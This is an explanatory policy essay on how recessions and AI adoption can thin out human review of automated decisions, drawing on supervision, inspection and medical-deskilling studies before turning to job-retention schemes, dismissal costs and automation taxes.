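Suppose a benefits agency makes 12,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. It has 40 reviewers, who each check 60 randomly chosen cases a day and spot 80% of the errors they see. Then a recession cuts the team to 15 while more people apply for help, and the agency uses AI to decide 30,000 cases a day with the same error rate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
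| Decisions a day | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong decisions (2%) | 240 | 600 |
| Reviewers | 40 | 15 |
| Cases checked | 2,400 (20%) | 900 (3%) |
| Errors in the checked cases | 48 | 18 |
| Errors caught (80%) | 38 | 14 |
| Errors missed | 202 | 586 |

The last row comes from a simple formula:

errors missed = all errors × (1 − share of errors that reviewers see × share of those that they spot)

Before the cuts, this gives 240 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.80), or about 202 missed errors. The full team missed 84% of errors, mostly because four in five cases never reached a reviewer.

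Most of the increase in missed errors comes from the larger caseload. If the agency had cut its team to 15 but still made 12,000 decisions, it would have missed 226 errors a day. If it had kept all 40 reviewers but made 30,000 decisions, it would have missed 562. A reviewer in this example catches about one error a day however many decisions the agency makes. An agency can therefore weaken its oversight by handing more decisions to AI, even if it keeps all its reviewers.

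The small team can still tell whether the system as a whole is getting worse. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the 15 reviewers would find about 29 errors a day instead of 14 and would soon notice the change. A fault that affects only 30 people a day is much easier to overlook. Reviewers would see about six of those 30 cases each day if they checked 20% of all cases, but only about one if they checked 3%.

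### What triage would have to achieve

The agency could use AI to score every decision for its risk of error and give reviewers the 900 riskiest cases instead of a random sample. If those cases contained half of all the errors, reviewers would see 300 errors and catch 240 of them, leaving 360 of the 600 total uncaught.

That is still more than the 202 errors the full team missed each day, but the agency now makes far more decisions. With triage, an applicant's chance of receiving a wrong decision that nobody corrects falls from 1.7% to 1.2%.

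| Share of all errors that triage puts in the reviewed 3% | Wrong decisions among the 900 cases | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (no better than chance) | 18 | 586 |
| 6% | 36 | 571 |
| 20% | 120 | 504 |
| 50% | 300 | 360 |
| 83% | 498 | 202 |

The software has to put 20% of all errors in the reviewed cases, nearly seven times as many as random selection would, to catch the same proportion as the full team did. It has to find 83% of all errors to keep the number missed at 202, and more than half of the cases it selects must be wrong.

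OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces they cover, according to Conversable Economist (2024). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an OSHA programme that chose some workplaces at random. They estimate that using machine learning to choose workplaces could have helped OSHA prevent up to twice as many injuries. At the upper end of that estimate, an inspectorate could lose almost half its staff and prevent as many injuries as before.

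In the benefits example, however, doubling the reviewers' chance of seeing an error reduces the number missed only from 586 to 571. Software should be better at finding wrong decisions that are already in a file than at predicting accidents that haven't happened yet. But the benefits agency would need a far larger improvement than the one Johnson and colleagues estimate for OSHA.

Triage can also hide its own failures, because reviewers who open only the cases that software selects never see the errors it overlooks, and the software cannot learn from them. The danger is greatest when the AI that scores the decisions has the same weaknesses as the AI that made them. An agency can guard against this by using 100 of its 900 daily checks on randomly chosen cases that the software rated safe. In the example where triage finds half the errors, those 100 checks would find about one error a day,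 enough to estimate after a month or two how many errors triage was missing. Diverting those checks would reduce the number of errors caught by at most 27 a day.

Finally, reviewers must remain good at spotting errors. Even if the software sent them every wrong decision, the agency would miss more than 202 errors if reviewers spotted fewer than about 66% of them.

### When fewer people are watching

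So far the error rate has stayed at 2%. It could rise as reviewers leave, because people who expect a check tend to be more careful. The effect is hard to measure because supervisors usually concentrate on the riskiest firms, which makes supervision look as if it causes trouble. Researchers need cases in which supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the firms' risk.

In September 1983, a regional regulator of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers, moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. The regulator covered five southern states and moved at short notice, mainly to be near a better airport. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two field supervisors remained for nearly 500 thrifts.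 In the later years of the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts.

Thrifts in the five states then moved money into commercial property, land and construction loans, which were riskier than home loans. These investments had made up about 7.5% of their assets. Over the next two years, the share rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules. Commercial banks in the same states had a different supervisor and showed no such increase, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation. The extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when other regions sent staff to help.

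By then thrifts already held many of the risky loans. In the published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche found that the lapse in supervision made thrifts more likely to fail. It also made the failures more expensive, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts. The episode was extreme, since the division lost more than three-quarters of its staff and many thrifts had very little capital left to lose.

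Smaller differences in supervision seem to matter too. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) compared similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Each of the twelve districts spends extra time on its largest banks, so a bank that ranks among the largest in its district gets more supervision than a similar bank that does not. They estimate that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings. The closely supervised banks also had 15–25% fewer problem loans, relative to their size, and did not grow noticeably more slowly or earn less. The reduction in risk was greater in downturns, which suggests that a recession is a bad time to lose supervisors. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that differences in local competition could explain part of the result.

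Regulators sometimes close field offices and supervise banks from farther away. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* that banks whose local office had closed paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* that such banks had larger loan losses and failed more often in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, so the damage from closing an office can stay hidden until the next recession.

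The evidence on workplace inspections is even cleaner, because California chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the state could have inspected but did not. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. Johnson and colleagues found a similar effect in the OSHA programme they studied, where each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. At that rate, 1,000 fewer such inspections would mean roughly 2,400 more serious injuries.

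These results apply only partly to AI. A bank or factory owner can decide to take more risk when nobody is checking, whereas claims software makes the same number of mistakes whether or not anyone reviews it. But people choose the software's settings, decide how quickly to fix known faults and are responsible for its results, and they may well take less care if a reviewer is unlikely to question them.

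### Attention and skill

A reviewer who checks 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If a short-staffed agency raises the quota to 120, each case gets four minutes. The agency's records will show twice as many checks per reviewer, but if reviewers now spot 40% of errors instead of 80%, each catches no more errors than before.

Hurried reviewers are especially prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When the screen shows a recommendation, agreeing with it is the quickest way to finish a case. Automation bias may have contributed to the many wrong fraud findings by investigators at Michigan's unemployment agency.

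Medicine offers more direct evidence of how people work alongside detection software. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had such software. If doctors search less of the image themselves, they are less likely to notice a polyp that the software misses.

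People can also ignore a machine when it is right. In their trial in Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found that the software did not help experienced doctors find more polyps. They suggest some of these doctors may have disliked it. Its sound signal irritated some users, and false alarms could be exhausting.

Doctors who use AI might also get worse at finding polyps without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it for some patients. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell by 6 percentage points. The Norwegian trial found no such loss.

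| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the "after" period | While the doctors used AI for other patients | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What doctors had to find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5mm or more |
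| Share of colonoscopies in which they found it | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 29.7%, then 30.0% |

Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may explain the conflict. Doctors who switch between working with and without AI may search less carefully on the days without it, then recover once the software is gone entirely. If so, the Polish doctors had changed their habits but kept their skill.

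Neither study is conclusive. The Polish comparison covered only three months on either side of the change, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. In Norway, the less experienced doctors had nearly two years of practice between their first colonoscopies in the trial and the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

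If benefits reviewers lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors, they would spot 63% of errors instead of 80%. Even with perfect triage, the agency in the example would then miss 221 errors a day, which is more than the original team missed without triage. Applying a result from medicine to paperwork is a big assumption, but an agency could easily test it by occasionally giving its reviewers cases without the AI's verdict.

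### Knowledge, trainees and the power to intervene

Some of what reviewers know is not in any manual. A claims reviewer may remember that one repair shop inflates its bills, or that a certain form confuses elderly applicants. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (Gopalan and colleagues, 2017) attributes the rise in banks' risk after supervisors' offices closed partly to the loss of "soft information", which is hard to gather from far away. Risk rose more where a closure had lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor.

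Ford executive Charles Poon said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI would be enough to produce a high-quality car (Quartz, 2026). Some of its most experienced engineers had left before anyone put their knowledge into the automated systems (Torquecafe). By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8bn a year. The company hired 350 veteran engineers over three years (Rogelberg, 2026). These engineers now look for weaknesses in designs before production, correct the AI tools and train younger staff.

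A shortage of juniors takes longer to have an effect. Suppose an office has 40 experienced reviewers, two of whom retire every year, and a junior needs five years to become experienced. If the office stops hiring juniors for five years, it still has 40 experienced reviewers at the end of that time, because juniors already in training replace those who retire. Management then starts hiring again and believes it has solved the problem, but the new juniors will not be ready for another five years. Ten more reviewers retire in that time, leaving 30.

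AI might shorten the training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own, but the study covered only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors did better with the software but showed no clear improvement after it was removed.

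An organisation can also keep the people who find errors but lose those who can get them corrected. At the thrift regulator, examiners checked the books and recorded facts but could not demand corrections, such as an end to bad lending. That was the job of the field supervisors, most of whom resigned. Far more of the examiners stayed, but they carried out fewer examinations during the disruption.

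An institution can also lose the practical ability to switch off an AI system while keeping the formal power to do so. If the agency in the example turned off its AI, its 15 reviewers might decide 900 cases a day by hand, and 29,100 applicants would join the queue every day. A manager who suspected a fault would have to choose between letting the AI make some wrong decisions and leaving almost all applicants waiting. With enough trained staff to handle at least the urgent cases, the manager could reasonably stop the system and investigate.

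### Whether reviewers come back

Several companies have reversed AI job cuts. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service jobs. It withdrew the plan within weeks and said it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age. The staff union said calls were increasing and that team leaders had to answer some of them. The bank could reverse the decision easily because it was recent, and it let the employees keep their jobs.

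Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a weaker example than its fame suggests. It had said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and said the company was hiring people again. But Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new hiring had started with two freelance agents. Klarna otherwise kept its policy of not replacing employees who left.

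Nobody knows how often employers reverse AI-related job cuts (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). *AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) reports that nearly 20% of US workers replaced by AI are being asked back, and that they want higher pay and more job security. The consultancy Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. It expects them to reverse half of those cuts, but by hiring offshore or at lower pay (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*). If employers offer less while former staff ask for more, many of the most experienced people will probably not return. When the Internal Revenue Service invited former employees back in 2025, only a third accepted.

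Bussewitz reports that hiring managers in finance, law and healthcare told the recruitment firm Robert Half they had refilled jobs after AI-related cuts because the work needed human oversight or quality control. But most of the well-known reversals of such cuts involve customer service, where, unlike in review work, angry callers quickly reveal mistakes.

The thrift regulator shows how long recovery can take even when an institution wants its staff back. Before the move, its president warned that people with supervisory skills were hard to find in any job market. The federal government then ordered staff reductions at the end of 1983, which hurt recruitment. In the following fiscal year, the share of examiners who were trainees was about twice as high in the region as it was nationally. The number of examinations did not return to its earlier level until 1986.

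By then, many thrifts had gone two or three years without a full examination. Ten other regions agreed to send 250 staff in total for six weeks of intensive examinations, and enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year. The San Francisco office sent nobody, because thrifts in California were in trouble too. In a national recession, most agencies would be in San Francisco's position, and if they had all cut reviewers at the same time, none would have people to lend.

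This evidence suggests that organisations can rebuild lost oversight capacity, and those with money to hire may even find it easier in a recession. But replacing experienced staff takes years, and some of the damage done in the meantime is permanent. New supervisors stopped the thrifts from making more risky loans, for example, but could not undo the ones they had already made.

### AI that checks every case

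The opposing view is that AI could make oversight better than it has ever been. Even the full team of 40 left 80% of decisions unchecked, and few agencies could afford to have a person read everything. AI can read every file and choose which ones a person should see.

Ford already works partly in this way. According to Rogelberg, Ford has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants that check details such as hose and electrical connections. When the software finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who can fix the problem before the part moves on. Ford rose from tenth place among mainstream brands to first in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality. It credits both the AI and the veteran engineers, but it added them over the same period, so the ranking cannot separate their effects. Ford still expects recalls and warranty repairs to cost more than $1bn this year.

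The Norwegian trial is a better test of AI as a second reviewer. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5mm in 39.5% of colonoscopies with the software on, compared with 31.9% without it. Experienced doctors found one in 26.7% with the software and 28.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An agency that had lost its senior staff might therefore gain the most from such a tool.

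AI could also make reviews more consistent. Before the 13 Norwegian doctors had the software, their detection rates ranged from 12% to 46%, though some of the gap reflects differences in their patients. Software can apply one standard to everyone, but if that standard is wrong, it repeats the same mistake in every similar case, as Michigan's fraud system did. A second human reviewer might disagree with the first, but running the same program again does little to check its first answer. Language models can also give different answers when they read the same file twice, so an agency has to test their consistency before relying on it.

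Whether an AI reviewer needs human reviewers alongside it depends largely on how often it flags correct decisions as wrong. Suppose it reads all 30,000 decisions in the earlier example, 600 of which are wrong. The agency can let it change any decision it flags, or have the 15 human reviewers check as many flagged decisions as they can. Assume the human reviewers still spot 80% of real errors and never mistake a correct decision for a wrong one.

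| Quality of the AI reviewer | Wrong decisions left if AI changes them alone | Wrong decisions left if people check its flags |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 60% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions | 1,710 | 458 |
| Finds 60% of errors, wrongly flags 1% | 534 | 312 |
| Finds 90% of errors, wrongly flags 0.1% | 89 | 168 |

The poor AI reviewer nearly triples the number of wrong decisions when it works alone, because it changes 1,470 correct decisions to wrong ones. It also produces 1,830 flags a day, about twice as many as the human reviewers can open. Human review helps a lot with the middle AI reviewer. With the best one, the agency does better without human review of each flag, because the human reviewers reject one in five of its valid corrections. Working alone, the best AI reviewer leaves fewer than half as many errors as the original team of 40 did with a much smaller caseload.

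An agency therefore needs to know which row describes its software before it cuts reviewers. It can find out by planting errors in a few hundred old files, mixing them with files that experienced staff have confirmed as correct, and counting how many errors the AI finds and how many false alarms it raises. The test needs experienced reviewers to prepare and judge the files, so it is much easier to run while they still work there. Michigan's food-aid department, which still has its specialists, could run this test on its case reader now.

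## Job-retention schemes, dismissal costs and taxes on machines

Governments can keep experienced reviewers and other staff in their jobs through a recession by paying part of the wages of underused staff, making dismissals expensive, or taxing the machines that replace people. European wage-subsidy schemes saved many jobs in 2008–2009, though some of those jobs disappeared later anyway. The best studies of these schemes measured employment and hours but not the use of machines, so they don't show whether the schemes slowed automation. The case for using dismissal rules and automation taxes to slow AI's replacement of workers rests mostly on economic models.

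Under the adoption rule, a firm automates when the savings exceed the installation cost plus the profit it loses during the switch. The policies affect different parts of this rule. Job-retention schemes pay for idle hours, which makes replacing staff less urgent. Dismissal costs and automation taxes raise the cost of switching, and tax breaks for equipment lower it.

### Short-time work in Germany

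Under short-time work, a firm cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the state replaces part of the pay they lose. Germany used its scheme, called Kurzarbeit, heavily in 2009. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, employees received 60% of the after-tax pay they had lost, or 67% if they had children.

Suppose a clerk without children earns €3,000 a month, or €2,000 after tax, and the firm halves the clerk's hours. After-tax pay falls to, say, €1,150. The state pays 60% of the lost €850, which is €510, so the clerk takes home €1,660.

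The firm saves €1,500 in pay but still owes social security contributions on the hours the clerk doesn't work. Employers normally pay 80% of the total due on those hours, according to the IMF's *Kurzarbeit* (2020). In 2009 the government began refunding half of what employers paid, or up to all of it if they trained the staff. If contributions are 40% of pay, split equally between employer and employee, the clerk costs the firm the following amounts.

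| | Monthly cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| Full hours | €3,600 |
| Half hours, normal rules | €2,280 |
| Half hours, half of the contributions refunded | €2,040 |
| Half hours, all of the contributions refunded | €1,800 |

With a full refund, the firm pays half the usual cost for half the usual work. Without the scheme, it would have to pay the clerk a full month's wages for half a month's work, or dismiss the clerk and train someone new when sales recovered.

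Many German employees build up credit by working overtime, and employers had to draw on that credit before they could use the scheme. In May 2009 the government extended the maximum duration of the benefit from 18 to 24 months, according to XpertHR's *Germany*.

The number of people on short-time work in Germany peaked at more than 1.5 million. Brenke, Rinne and Zimmermann, in *Short-Time Work*, estimate that unemployment would have risen about twice as much without it. The IMF notes that Germany was the only G7 country where employment did not fall in 2009, even though output shrank by almost 6%. The overtime credits also helped, and Brenke and colleagues think conditions particular to Germany were probably a large part of why unemployment rose only mildly.

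The emergency extensions may have saved few additional jobs. *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) found that Germany's standing rules saved jobs cheaply but that the government's discretionary changes were "completely ineffective". Employers can plan around rules they already know, which may explain the difference. Brey and Hertweck studied rich countries generally and also found that having a scheme before the crisis mattered. The schemes' effect on unemployment weakened as more workers joined.

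### Saved jobs and postponed losses

Almost any German firm in difficulty could use the scheme, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar firms that were ineligible. They can make better comparisons in Switzerland, France and Italy.

In Switzerland, cantonal employment agencies differed widely in how readily they approved applications for short-time work. Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession*, compared workplaces whose applications were approved with workplaces whose applications were not. They estimate that without the scheme, the 7,880 workplaces on it in 2009 would have dismissed about 20,500 people into unemployment by 2012, more than a third of whom would have become long-term unemployed. The scheme therefore prevented dismissals rather than merely delaying them, and the savings on unemployment benefits may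 have covered its cost.

France also left approval to local officials. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, used differences in approval rates between areas to compare firms that had suffered similar losses. In the fifth of firms with the worst outlook, each additional worker on the scheme saved 0.6 jobs in 2009, and those firms grew faster up to 2011. In the other four-fifths, the scheme reduced hours but had no detectable effect on the number of jobs, so the state was paying for jobs that were not at risk.

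Those payments made the French scheme much more expensive. Each job saved cost about 7% of a year's labour costs at the worst-hit firms, but 45% once Cahuc and colleagues included the subsidies to all other firms. In a shorter account of the work, they suggest paying only when a firm cuts hours deeply, because small cuts seldom mean a job is in danger. They would also charge firms more if they use the scheme often.

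During Italy's long slump, its job-retention scheme replaced about 80% of lost earnings, up to a cap, and firms paid a fee of only 3–4.5% of the subsidy. To qualify, firms needed more than 15 employees. Eligibility also depended partly on administrative codes and rules from the 1970s, so one firm could qualify while a similar firm in the same narrow industry did not. Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, used both rules to find comparable firms without access. Firms on the scheme cut hours per employee by about 40% and had about 40% more employees than they would have had without it.

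Many of these jobs did not last. The least productive quarter of firms were almost four times as likely to join the scheme as the most productive quarter, and joining had no long-run effect on employment at the least productive firms. Three years later, their workers had the same employment and earnings as people laid off by similarly unproductive firms. Workers at highly productive firms did significantly better than their laid-off counterparts.

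The scheme also made it harder for other firms to grow, because workers stayed where they were. Giupponi and Landais calculate that without it, Italian unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher during the recession, but productivity would also have been about 2% higher. Cooper, Meyer and Schott, in *The Employment and Output Effects of Short-Time Work in Germany*, concluded that the German scheme also held down unemployment but significantly reduced output, because firms filled fewer of their vacancies.

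The Swiss and Italian results differ largely because Italy soon fell into a second recession. Short-time work preserves a job until demand returns, so it doesn't help if demand never recovers. AI can permanently remove the demand for a worker. The claims office in the earlier example had 100 staff, AI that could do a fifth of their work, and a recession that cut the workload by 10%. That left work for 72 people. With short-time work, the manager could keep all 100 on shorter hours, but there would be work for only 80 after the recession, so the scheme would save eight jobs and postpone the loss of 20.

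### Whether short-time work slows automation

The Swiss, French and Italian studies mainly tracked jobs, hours and firm survival. They do not show whether firms on the schemes installed more or fewer machines.

In theory, job-retention schemes could either slow automation or speed it up. An employer that pays little for idle hours has less reason to rush to replace its workers. But those workers also have time to install and learn a new system, and the state is paying for much of that time. Some schemes openly encouraged this. In 2009 French firms could apply on the grounds of "modernization, restructuring and transformation", although Cahuc and colleagues studied only applications based on economic difficulty. Italian firms could stay on the scheme for up to 24 months if they were reorganising, or 12 if they were in crisis. Germany runs a separate form of short-time work mainly for restructuring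 companies, according to Eurofound (2015). It helps match workers to jobs elsewhere and can subsidise their wages for up to six months while they try out another employer.

The slower decline of routine jobs in Europe's hardest-hit industries would fit a braking effect, but expensive dismissals could explain it equally well.

A scheme that keeps staff employed while automation goes ahead might be better for oversight than one that stops automation. An insurer that installed an AI claims system during 12 months of short-time work would still have experienced reviewers to test it.

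A job-retention scheme would help public agencies much less, because it pays for hours an employer no longer needs, while a benefits office is busier in a recession. Federal aid to states would help that office more directly.

American employers have hardly used short-time work, whereas in April 2020 it covered about 15% of employees in Germany, 31% in Italy and 35% in France. Giupponi and Landais found that 26 US states had short-time work programmes in operation that year, but that subsidised labour hoarding was "almost non-existent" and unemployment insurance absorbed most of the shock. Congress did give small firms loans that they did not have to repay if they kept their staff. But a subsidy for a whole payroll also pays for people who are fully occupied. Cahuc and colleagues judge short-time work cheaper than wage subsidies because an employer can limit it to the jobs and hours at risk.

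### The cost of dismissing people

Severance pay, legal risk and long notice periods all make it more expensive to replace someone. With a dismissal cost, the firm automates only when

savings > installation cost + lost profit + dismissal cost × number of people dismissed

In the original example, the firm adopted its system in a slump because it saved $5m and cost $4m. If the system replaces 50 people and each dismissal costs $30,000, the total cost rises to $5.5m, which exceeds the savings, so the firm keeps its staff. It could also install the system and wait for 50 people to retire or resign, which would avoid the dismissal cost but delay the savings.

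The same law can make a firm less willing to hire. Suppose a clerk costs $60,000 a year and the firm expects to need one for three years. If it then has to pay $30,000 to dismiss the clerk, the average cost rises to $70,000 a year. Software that does the job for $65,000 a year would then be cheaper than the clerk, though it would be more expensive without the law. Dismissal costs can therefore protect people who already have jobs while encouraging employers to automate jobs that become vacant.

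Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, explores both effects in a simulated labour market with 300 people and 25 firms. AI systems enter the market as if they were workers. They compete for openings, and firms choose the cheapest adequate candidate. Fofanah treats hiring an AI and buying software as the same event, since either way the firm fills a position at a certain cost. A firm also replaces an existing employee when

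12 × (wage − cost of the AI) > cost of dismissal

If the wage is 1 per period and an AI costs 0.7, a firm that replaces a worker with an AI saves 3.6 over 12 periods. A dismissal cost of 2 does not prevent the replacement, but a cost of 8 does, which amounts to a ban. Fofanah ran each version 30 times and compared it with the same market without AI.

| | Dismissals per run | Human jobs lost per run |
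|---|---|---|
| AI costs 70% of the wage, dismissal costs 2 | About 22 | 12.2 |
| AI costs 70% of the wage, dismissals banned | 0 | 5.0 |
| AI costs as much as a person, dismissal costs 2 | 0 | 27.7 |

The ban prevents about 60% of the losses. The other five jobs disappear because firms use AI to fill openings that would otherwise have gone to people. Most workers whom firms dismiss in the first version find other work, but they compete for the same openings, which adds to the losses.

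The last row is stranger, because more people end up without work when AI is expensive. Cheap AI lets firms expand from about 250 positions to 312, and people get some of the new ones. When AI costs as much as a person, firms grow only to 277 positions, but AI still takes more than a third of the work, because Fofanah assumes that an AI can apply to several firms per period while people find openings slowly. Limiting the AI to one application per period hardly changes the result, since it never gets tired, never waits for better pay and never fails the initial screening.

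The simulation cannot be used to estimate how many jobs a real dismissal law would save, because its numbers are invented. Its wages also never change, so people cannot compete by accepting lower pay. It does show why a rule about dismissals addresses only part of the problem, since firms can also cut jobs by hiring fewer people. The rule misses a larger part when firms have little room to expand, as is usually the case in a recession. In a version where extra output quickly lowers the price, AI eliminates 21.6 jobs, 13.0 of them through reduced hiring.

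At an insurer, a dismissal law would protect today's senior adjusters but do nothing for the trainees who should succeed them.

A notice rule is a mild dismissal cost. US federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' warning before a mass layoff or plant closure. Even if a clerk on $60,000 a year did no useful work during that time, the delay would cost about $10,000, too little to change most decisions about software that will run for years. The rule mainly helps by giving workers time to look for other jobs and, if an insurer announces that it is closing its review team, giving a regulator two months to ask who will do the checks.

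A disclosure rule would require employers to state whether AI was a reason for a layoff. It would barely affect the cost of automation, but it could improve on the voluntary explanations that outplacement firms now collect. Employers could still pick whichever reason sounded best.

### Tax breaks that favour machines

Governments often fight recessions by letting firms deduct the cost of new equipment from their taxable profit sooner than usual. The aim is to revive investment, but the deduction also applies to machines that replace people.

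A firm that pays tax at 21% and buys a $3m system saves $126,000 in tax each year if it deducts the cost evenly over five years. Those savings are worth about $500,000 today at an interest rate of 8%. If the firm can deduct the full cost at once, it saves $630,000 immediately, which makes the system about $130,000, or 4%, cheaper.

That is a modest discount and would change the decision only for firms that were already close to buying. The effect on cash is larger, because the first year's tax bill falls by five times as much, and a firm that cannot borrow in a slump may need that cash. But a firm needs profits to deduct the cost from. The firm in the earlier example makes only $2m in a slump, so it could not use the whole deduction that year.

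Firms already deduct wages when they pay them, so the tax break lowers the cost of machines but not of workers. It also does little for AI that firms rent by the month, since they can usually deduct the rent immediately too. It reduces costs most for robots, scanners and computers that firms own.

A temporary tax break that expires when the recession ends also gives firms a reason to buy machines during the slump instead of a year or two later. This adds to the bunching of adoption in recessions that opportunity cost already causes. A government could thus pay firms to keep clerks through short-time work while giving the same firms a tax break for replacing them. Zhang finds that firms with many routine workers invest relatively more in machines during downturns, which suggests that some would use both schemes, but the finding does not separate the effect of tax from other motives.

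### A tax on automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for the opposite approach. It starts from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces people with AI, it keeps all the savings, but every firm in the market loses some of the spending those people can no longer afford.

Suppose seven competing firms each pay $100 in wages for a task that AI can do for $30. A firm that automates the task saves $70. The worker who did it makes up 30% of the lost wages through a new job or benefits, and so is $70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, so the seven firms together lose $35 in sales. The firm that automated bears one seventh of that loss, or $5, and its rivals bear the other $30.

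Automation also gets harder as a firm automates more tasks. If the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from $0 for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, the firms choose as follows.

| | One firm deciding alone | All seven deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per task | $70 | $70 |
| Lost sales that count in the decision | $5 | $35 |
| Gain before the cost of fitting AI in | $65 | $35 |
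| Share of tasks automated | 65% | 35% |

Every firm would earn more if all of them stopped at 35%. But whatever its rivals do, each firm makes more money by going to 65%, so a voluntary agreement would not hold. A tax of $30 per automated task makes each firm count the sales its rivals lose, and it then stops at 35% by itself. In general,

tax per task = sales lost per task × (1 − 1 / number of firms)

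A monopolist would need no tax, because it bears the whole loss. The excess is greatest where many small firms compete.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to compare the tax with better-known policies. A universal basic income or a tax on profits changes how much money firms make but not the gain from automating one more task, so neither affects the decision to automate. Retraining helps because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. Severance pay helps for the same reason and also reduces what firms save by automating. Severance of $20 per task would narrow the gap in the example from 30 percentage points to about 21. In their model, only the automation tax closes the gap, and the government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later.

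The model does not include a recession, but its formula implies that the right tax would be higher in one, because dismissed workers find new jobs more slowly. If they recovered only 10% of their lost income, the seven firms would lose $45 in sales per task and the tax would rise to about $39. Few governments would want to raise a tax on business investment during a recession.

### Objections to the tax

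The size of the tax depends on how much displaced workers would have spent with the firms that automate. This could plausibly be half their income across the whole economy, but not within one industry. An insurer's former clerks spend most of their money on rent, food and transport, so insurers could automate heavily without hurting one another much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because the lost spending affects every other industry too. That makes the tax an economy-wide policy and the right rate for any particular firm harder to judge.

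In the basic model, firm owners spend nothing on the firms' products. If they spent part of their extra profit on these products, the gap would be smaller. AI may also lower prices, and the paper acknowledges that its welfare measure understates what consumers gain from that.

There is little evidence yet of the damage the model predicts. Its distinctive sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, but US corporate profits rose in the third quarter of 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that displacement has not reached the scale needed to cause this damage, and describe their result as a vulnerability, not an active crisis.

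The tax would also be hard to collect. A tax office would have to know which tasks a firm had automated. It could demand payroll and purchasing records, as the paper suggests, but these would not settle the harder cases. Michigan's AI case reader, for example, examines food-aid files that nobody had time to open. If a tax counted each of those reviews as an automated task, it would penalise the state for checking more of its work. Firms could also move the work abroad, so the paper suggests international coordination or border charges like those some governments use for carbon.

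Even a well-designed tax on machines would correct only for workers' lost spending. It would treat a data-entry clerk and a reviewer on the same salary alike, although losing the reviewer's oversight may do far more harm.

### Whether to slow adoption at all

Slowing AI delays the improvements it brings for everyone. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) tries to weigh that delay against the harm of adopting AI quickly. The model fixes the final extent of automation at 35% of all work and varies only the speed. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path, and 4.4 years on the fast path.

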